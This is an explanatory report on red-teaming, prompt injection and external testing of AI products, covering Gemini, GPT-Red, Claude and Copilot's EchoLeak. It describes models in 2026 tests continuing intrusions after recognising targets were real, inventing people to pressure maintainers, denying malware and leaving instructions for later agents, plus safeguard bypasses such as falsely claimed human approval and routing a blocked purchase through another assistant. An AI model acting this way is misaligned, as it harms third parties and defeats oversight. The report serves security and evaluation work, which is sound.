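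The team then turned successful attacks into training data for Gemini 2.5. It used a fourth method to expand them into many thousands of variants, which it placed in varied conversations. To get examples of good behaviour, the team ran the model with an explicit warning against leaking private data and kept the answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used adversarial reinforcement learning. Google left the calendar function out of the adversarial training data to see whether resistance learned on email and other tools would carry over to it.

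The table shows each method's best success rate at stealing a passport number, after a fresh search against each model. Neither model had any safeguards around it.

| Function and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
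| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. The average overstates the benefit of the retraining, because an attacker can use whichever method works best. Against such an attacker, the email rate fell by a little under half, and the calendar rate hardly changed.

Google also tested the new model, Gemini 2.5, with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The 1,799 prompts used five tools that were not in the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The paper acknowledges that relying on this test alone would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The 18% isn't strictly comparable with the 94.6%, because it covers a large mixed set of attacks, while the 94.6% is for the best single attack in one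 scenario.

A fresh search against the defended model doesn't always produce a stronger attack, though. Google tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with all three methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method, attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimised against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, possibly because the defence gave the search misleading feedback without really protecting the model. Testers therefore need both kinds of attack.

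In the calendar scenario, a simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information worked far better than retraining. The warning held TAP's adaptive success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But it would get in the way whenever a user wants the assistant to share private data, for example by filling in a visa form. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one function call, and might be less effective against longer attacks. They conclude that retraining is worth doing, since it didn't noticeably hurt Gemini's general performance, but that nobody should rely on it alone.

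### Stronger attackers and uneven scores in 2026

OpenAI went on to build bigger attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task, so they can't win by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind, and Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, calls it the largest documented safety training run.

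GPT-Red is a strong attacker. On a set of scenarios outside its own training, it found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI's announcement did not include how many attempts each side made, which makes the comparison less informative. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it attacked the real machine, where it got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had the agent order new stock worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the account.

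OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. One early version found a class of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable variant of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

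That figure is a poor guide to the risk for a browser agent, which comes mostly from text the agent finds for itself. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an August update to OpenAI's safety documentation gave average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% on the other two variants, Terra and Luna. Sol's rate for indirect attacks is about 75 times its rate for direct ones.

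OpenAI's models look weaker still in a test by outsiders. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, published for its own model and others on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, compared with 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Terra and Luna did worse than Sol on this benchmark, but better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests.

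Anthropic gains from this comparison, but the benchmark is at least Gray Swan's and not OpenAI's own. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a 20% success rate within 15 attempts implies an average of at least about 1.5% per attempt. It is harder to explain why GPT-5.6 was barely better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, since OpenAI had trained it against GPT-Red and found it much more robust than earlier models. The more likely explanation seems to be that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack much better than prompt injection in general. Another possibility is that the benchmark's tasks differ from those OpenAI cares about.

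Anthropic also tests its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards helped older Claude models about as much, so a developer can sometimes protect users considerably better without waiting for a new model.

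Results depend heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker tries. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%.

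Google has put more emphasis on controls around the model. For Chrome's Gemini agent, it added a separate model that vets the agent's actions without reading untrusted content, and it limited the agent to websites relevant to its task. Automated red-teaming systems test these defences by generating malicious websites in a sealed-off environment. SecurityWeek reports that these systems prioritise attacks through advertisements and user-posted content, which makes sense because attackers can place both on sites that people already trust. Google Cloud has since described this testing of Chrome as continuous.

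### Should developers attack their own systems?

The best argument for in-house red-teaming is that developers have access that outside testers rarely get. OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, and Google could attack versions of Gemini that it had not yet released. An internal team can also run an automated attacker continuously and turn successful attacks directly into training data, whereas an outsider has to report them and rely on the developer to act. A developer can also keep a powerful attacker private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red to keep it from people who would misuse it.

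However, the developer also chooses what counts as a failure. Each environment in GPT-Red's training specifies what the attacker controls and what it must achieve, and a problem outside those definitions earns no reward. Hacktron's *Pwning OpenAI Atlas Through Exposed Browser Internals* describes one such problem in Atlas. The browser gave special controls to pages on OpenAI's own websites, so an ordinary web flaw on one of those sites let an attacker watch the user's browsing and capture login tokens. The researchers found the problem by reading code for several days, whereas an attacker model trained to write prompt injections would not be rewarded for finding it.

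In a subtler example from Zenity's tests, Atlas would put a tablet in an Amazon shopping basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from buying the tablet. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's AI assistant to complete the purchase, and the assistant did. Atlas would have passed a test that checked only whether it made the purchase itself.

OpenAI answers that the automated attacker is one of several defences. The company also uses outside experts, pays researchers who report new injection routes, and monitors for attacks in real time. This is a reasonable answer, but it means OpenAI still depends on outsiders to notice what it didn't think to look for.

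Developers may also publish their successes and keep quiet about failures. OpenAI showed the resignation attack after it had shipped a fix. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented them publicly that August, including an attack that made Atlas message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. According to Gulf News, OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year. Delaying publication protects users while engineers work on a fix, but that doesn't justify withholding success rates, which would hardly help an attacker.

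This criticism was stronger in December 2025 than it is now. Google had already published the 94.6% figure that undercut its own results, Anthropic breaks its rates down by setting and number of attempts, and OpenAI has added figures for indirect attacks. But neither of OpenAI's accounts of its automated attackers gives the time from finding a flaw to fixing it, which would show how long users remain at risk.

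The most serious objection to an automated attacker is that it searches where its training taught it to search. Shi and colleagues admit that they trained and tested Gemini 2.5 with the same three methods and can't quantify its protection against methods they don't know. The WhatsApp attack got past Atlas's filters partly because OpenAI had built them for a narrower range of text than Zenity used. But Zenity also rated Atlas the best protected of the AI browsers it tested, so OpenAI's approach probably helped.

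Wallace replies that GPT-Red also works in environments, on models and in surrounding software that it wasn't trained on. That is good evidence that the attacker generalises, but users need the defence to generalise, and the Gray Swan scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggest that it may not have generalised much. A fairer test of each new model would use an attacker that wasn't used to train it, ideally one that the developer doesn't control. Government teams outside OpenAI have already tested its ChatGPT agent. Repeating old attacks is a useful supplement. OpenAI both repeated old attacks and ran new rounds of automated attacks for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it used its own attackers and described the work in terms of jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its own rules.

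OpenAI also has less control over the fix than it did. It announced in July 2026 that it would close Atlas (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*), and the browser stopped working on 9 August. Many of its abilities have since moved to a ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome. The extension has about 7 million users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. It can act on sites where the user is logged in, much as Atlas did. OpenAI says the protections it built for Atlas now cover its newer browsing features, but Google maintains Chrome and can change it without retraining or retesting OpenAI's agent.

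## Government testers with inside access to deployed models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited government testers to attack their products with tools the companies didn't build. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test under voluntary agreements, so the companies decide how much to show them. In 2025 the companies showed them a lot, including safeguard designs and models with protections removed, and the testers found serious flaws. A year later, models running without their usual protections attacked real people and organisations during two sets of tests, one of them run by AISI.

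### Two flaws in ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer and use websites where its user had logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

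The vulnerabilities were of a traditional software kind, and at first they seemed useless because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the whole chain worked about half the time. That is plenty for a criminal with more than one target. If attempts on different users succeed independently, three of them give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. (OpenAI writes that CAISI had initially thought the flaws unexploitable, while CyberScoop attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers.)

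Someone who tested only the software might well have rated these flaws as minor, and someone who tried only prompt injections might never have found them. CAISI's team included specialists in both fields and also used ChatGPT agent itself to help with the search.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The fix was probably fast partly because the flaws were in software on the company's own servers, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so outsiders have only the company's word that the fix worked.

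### Months of attacks on the safeguards

AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 to attack the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many harmful requests.

OpenAI gave the government testers prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and versions of the model with certain guardrails removed. These versions are useful because when a model refuses a harmful request, testers can't see whether the monitoring around it would have caught the answer. The testers could also read the monitor models' reasoning, switch off some protections to examine the others, and keep testing without having their accounts banned.

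The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI addressed by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. AISI also found configuration flaws that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Testers who examined only the classifier would have missed these flaws, because the material never reached it.

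By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks now required sophisticated techniques, and testers set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing. That seems right for an attacker using one account, but less convincing for one who spreads the work over many accounts, or who develops the attack on another company's model and tries it on OpenAI's only when it is ready.

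Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar range of access, from unprotected models to fully protected ones. Testers could build an attack on the unprotected model and adapt it to each added defence. They could also see the classifier's scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through.

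The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Some text that falsely claimed human approval got past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched the flaw. A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges led the company to restructure its safeguards, because blocking only that technique would have left the underlying weakness in place. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published its account. Anthropic didn't report how long any of the fixes took.

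### Who reports the results

Nearly all the public detail about these tests comes from the companies the institutes tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is just as brief, but it confirms that the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Even AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's progress appears in OpenAI's post. The institutes would presumably have objected to anything badly wrong in accounts they recommended, but neither published its own success rates or said which weaknesses remained.

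Part of AISI's purpose is to inform governments about the risks, so British officials may know much more than the public does. This doesn't help a hospital or bank deciding whether to give an agent access to its systems.

Inside access also makes it harder to say how dangerous a finding is. OpenAI points out that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach. That is true today, but a determined attacker can make up for a lack of access with time, and there are far more attackers than government testers. Testers could better judge the current danger by repeating each successful attack on the public product with only a customer's access. Even if the attack failed there, the weakness would still be worth fixing, particularly if the fix is easy.

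### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's later report on the incident showed that the company had missed warning signs and had gaps in its monitoring, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

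The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional network and retrieving hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

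Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, all against a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

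AISI had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, while comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

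Mythos 5 took 17 of these out-of-bounds actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed those instructions.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and backed up the denial from a second account. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this run in *Incident Report*. A maintainer refused the code, and the member of the public had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI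 found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI published its findings on 4 August. A second testing organisation reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Rules of engagement for live testing

All these models ran without some of the protections that customers get because, much as in 2025, testers can't find out what a model can do if a classifier keeps interrupting it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. Testing an unprotected model is therefore more dangerous in one respect than ordinary use of the product, and needs stricter limits.

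The Pentagon's cyber red teams agree on limits with the military commands they attack. The maintainers and companies in these incidents hadn't agreed to anything and didn't know a test was under way.

| | Anthropic, with Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
| Earliest known incident | April 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Discovery | 23–24 July, from a review of old transcripts | 28 July, from an alert about outgoing data |
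| Tests stopped | 23 July | Within about an hour of the alert |
| Outsiders told | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached by 30 July | Before publication on 4 August |

AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But the machines did not protect systems outside AISI from the agents. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He found the attacks unsurprising given that open access and the disabled classifiers. AISI replies, in effect, that open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it was too slow to reconsider. It now requires a justification for internet access in each case.

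Anthropic's failure was more basic, since nobody had checked that the environment was closed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. OpenAI's incident shows that even a verified environment needs monitoring, because a capable model may find a way out that the testers don't know about.

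Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, so when a model reached a real website, it had a reason to treat the site as part of the simulation. Anthropic now wants testers to instruct models, for example not to use the internet, rather than make statements that could turn out to be false. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because it had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need these instructions.

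Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go outside the intended scope to solve the challenge. Both organisations now want testers to confirm that a challenge has a legitimate solution before giving it to a model. This will help, but in some of AISI's runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to succeed within scope.

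People can't reliably react fast enough to stop an agent that acts in seconds. AISI's staff acted quickly, shutting everything down within an hour of the alert, but the malicious package from the Anthropic test ran on 15 systems in the hour or so it was online. Anthropic has therefore built a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the action runs, end the task and alert a human. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions.

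An automatic stop works only if the monitor has been told what the exercise permits, because cyber evaluations involve breaking into systems on purpose. Anthropic asks its partners to give the monitor the written scope of each exercise. Someone must also tell everyone else running tests in the same environment about the stop. Anthropic stopped its own evaluations on 23 July and notified Irregular four days later. A vendor that serves several developers would need to know much sooner.

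Late detection did more damage than slow reactions. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before general security monitoring raised an alert. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. The company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its transcripts, which is a poor way to find something this rare. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random 10% sample has a 53% chance of missing them all, and a 1% sample has about a 94% chance.

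**Notice to third parties.** Anthropic identified all three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations on the Monday. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Three days is short for corporate disclosure but long for a company that doesn't know someone has taken its credentials. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had approached. Neither AISI's published lessons nor Anthropic's practices for its partners include a deadline for warning outsiders. This is the most obvious gap in the new rules, and testers could easily close it by agreeing in advance who will warn outsiders and within how many hours.

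### How much the models were to blame

Better isolation should prevent most such incidents if they came mainly from careless set-ups. But if the models were also at fault, similar behaviour could appear in ordinary use, where there is no test environment to fix. On 30 July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. A month later, with AISI's incident also under examination, it described two faults in the models as well: motivated reasoning, which let a model explain away signs that its targets were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

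Anthropic has some experimental evidence of where the second fault might come from. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Flawed training can therefore produce this sort of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that it caused the real incidents. AISI is also still unsure how far its agents had recognised that they were dealing with real people.

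Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, before resuming both under the new rules. It also suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools. A pause like this requires someone with the authority to accept the delay. An accident in one test can also hold up all other testing, which gives testers another reason to be careful.

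### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Before then, government testers had mostly attacked finished or nearly finished products. Embedded evaluators would also be able to watch a model being trained and see how the company uses it internally.

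Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for inside access. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

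Anthropic moved first, and by 15 October it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could covertly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal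 workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the evaluation needs. This is narrower than the access of an employee, who can come across problems in other people's projects. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord that it and other companies signed in late September. The accord commits them only to a partnership with an independent auditor or evaluator.

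Security is one argument for narrower access, because anyone who holds a company's secrets becomes a target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably hesitate before copying its most valuable files to several small nonprofits. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment would address most of this concern, but it would make them somewhat less independent.

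Critics also doubt that the teams are big enough. METR's team at Anthropic has six people too, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He is right if an audit means checking everything, but a small team can still find a lot. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October two people published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where they also found a number of vulnerabilities.

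### Independence and access

An evaluator needs the company's cooperation to see anything important, and may need to publish things the company dislikes. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because Anthropic pays for its work directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

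Nonprofits have fewer conflicts of this kind. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay its own staff. It still depends on AI companies for access to their models, and according to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have provided it with free access and tokens (the units in which companies measure and charge for model use). CAISI and AISI also depend on companies for access. Governments pay their salaries, but a company that disliked their findings could give them less access next time.

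The terms of publication matter as much as the funding. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are fairly good because readers will at least know that something is missing.

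The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking in either case. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both them and the company.

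These arrangements are all voluntary, as is the White House accord, and the companies still largely decide which risks outsiders examine and what those outsiders may publish. Nothing described so far obliges a company to fix the problems an evaluator finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. A company could still ignore a failed claim, but the public would be able to see that it had failed.

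OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and in use within the company. They could find a fault long before it reaches a customer, but they don't replace the kind of work CAISI did on ChatGPT agent, a released product whose flaws were dangerous only in combination. METR's staff could study a training run for months without learning that a website can take over a user's session.

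## An outside researcher's report on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most people who could find a flaw in a fielded AI system don't work for its developer or a government. They have a customer's access or less, and nobody has to listen to them. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, was in this position when it found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that can read any email and files its user can. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

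### A leak without a click

An attacker could exploit the flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, just by sending an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the hidden instructions. It then put confidential information in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the information out when it displayed the answer, without the employee clicking on anything.

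*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack had to get past several protections, including a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on outside links and a limit on where Copilot's window could load content from. Each protection had a gap, and the danger came from combining the gaps, as it did with the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished a fix on its own servers in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the report to January and the final patch to May. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim Labs published its research. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

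Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak outside Aim Labs' research, so their description of it as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production is too strong. The basic method was not new either. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

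According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher discovered in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect private information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Labs had a version of the attack that needed no click, which suggests that the first fix blocked one method of attack but left the underlying weakness in place.

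### What customers could check

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw on its side, so customers didn't need to do anything. Unlike an ordinary software patch, a server-side fix reaches every customer at once and leaves no unpatched machines for attackers to find. But customers had no patch to inspect, so they had to rely on Microsoft's advisory and its word that the flaw was fixed.

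Customers also had no chance to protect themselves while Microsoft worked on the fix. Copilot's default configuration left users exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. A bank that knew this in February could have stopped using Copilot on mailboxes that receive outside email. Microsoft could hardly have warned thousands of businesses without also alerting attackers, so its silence is defensible, but it left customers with a risk they couldn't know about.

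The assurance that nobody had used the flaw also came from Microsoft, and customers would have struggled to confirm it. An attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the malicious email, and the leak would have looked like a broken image to the employee. The data could also leave through one of Microsoft's own services, so a company's network logs might well have shown only ordinary traffic to Microsoft.

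After 11 June, a customer could try the published attack on a test account and see it fail. This is worth doing, but it is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed, because a filter that blocks one published attack may miss the next variant. The researcher who found the flaw is usually in the best position to test the fix. A vendor could reassure its customers with little effort by inviting that researcher to attack the repaired product and publishing the result.

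### What a CVE entry records

EchoLeak's formal name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a unique number for vendors, customers and scanning tools to use. An entry normally lists the product, the affected versions, the type of weakness, a severity score and a link to the vendor's advice.

GCVE's (2025) copy of the entry shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published it on 11 June. The entry describes the flaw as "AI command injection" and files it under a general class of injection errors. It has a dash in place of a version number and a tag indicating that the product exists only as a hosted service.

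Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while NIST scored it 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over the network, without an account or any help from the user, and cause a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. The wider spread of harm accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the scores under the CVSS formula. A customer that urgently fixes only "critical" flaws, those scoring 9 or more, would have treated EchoLeak as urgent under Microsoft's score but not under NIST's.

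Even with these gaps, a CVE entry suits EchoLeak fairly well. The flaw was in one product, one company was responsible for it, and as far as anyone knows, the attack no longer worked after a certain date. The entry can't help a customer find unpatched copies, but it puts the flaw on a public record that the vendor can't quietly delete.

The model's tendency to follow instructions in a document is much harder to catalogue. An attack that exploits it works on some attempts and not others, results vary between model versions, and competing models have the same weakness. Microsoft could stop Copilot from leaking data this way without making the underlying model any harder to mislead. An entry for that weakness would have to list nearly every assistant on the market, and nobody could say when to mark it as fixed.

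*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on vulnerability disclosure, adds some practical problems. Somebody has to accept ownership of a flaw, a company may not want to reveal details of its data or model, and it is unclear what others would need to know to learn from a single incident. The paper proposes that an independent third party oversee reporting and guide the affected organisations.

Severity is also harder to score for a jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic observed that there was no agreed scale and proposed one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company modelled the scale on CVSS and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Quartz lists the scale's four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can use it, and how easily others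 could discover the technique.

SecurityBrief UK explains that under this draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives attackers more than they can already get elsewhere or makes a harmful task materially easier. The same jailbreak can become less severe as public tools improve, whereas EchoLeak's basic score doesn't depend on what else attackers have. Measuring the added danger makes sense, but it gives developers more room to argue that a finding doesn't matter, which is a problem while they grade the findings themselves.

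### The call for a safe harbour

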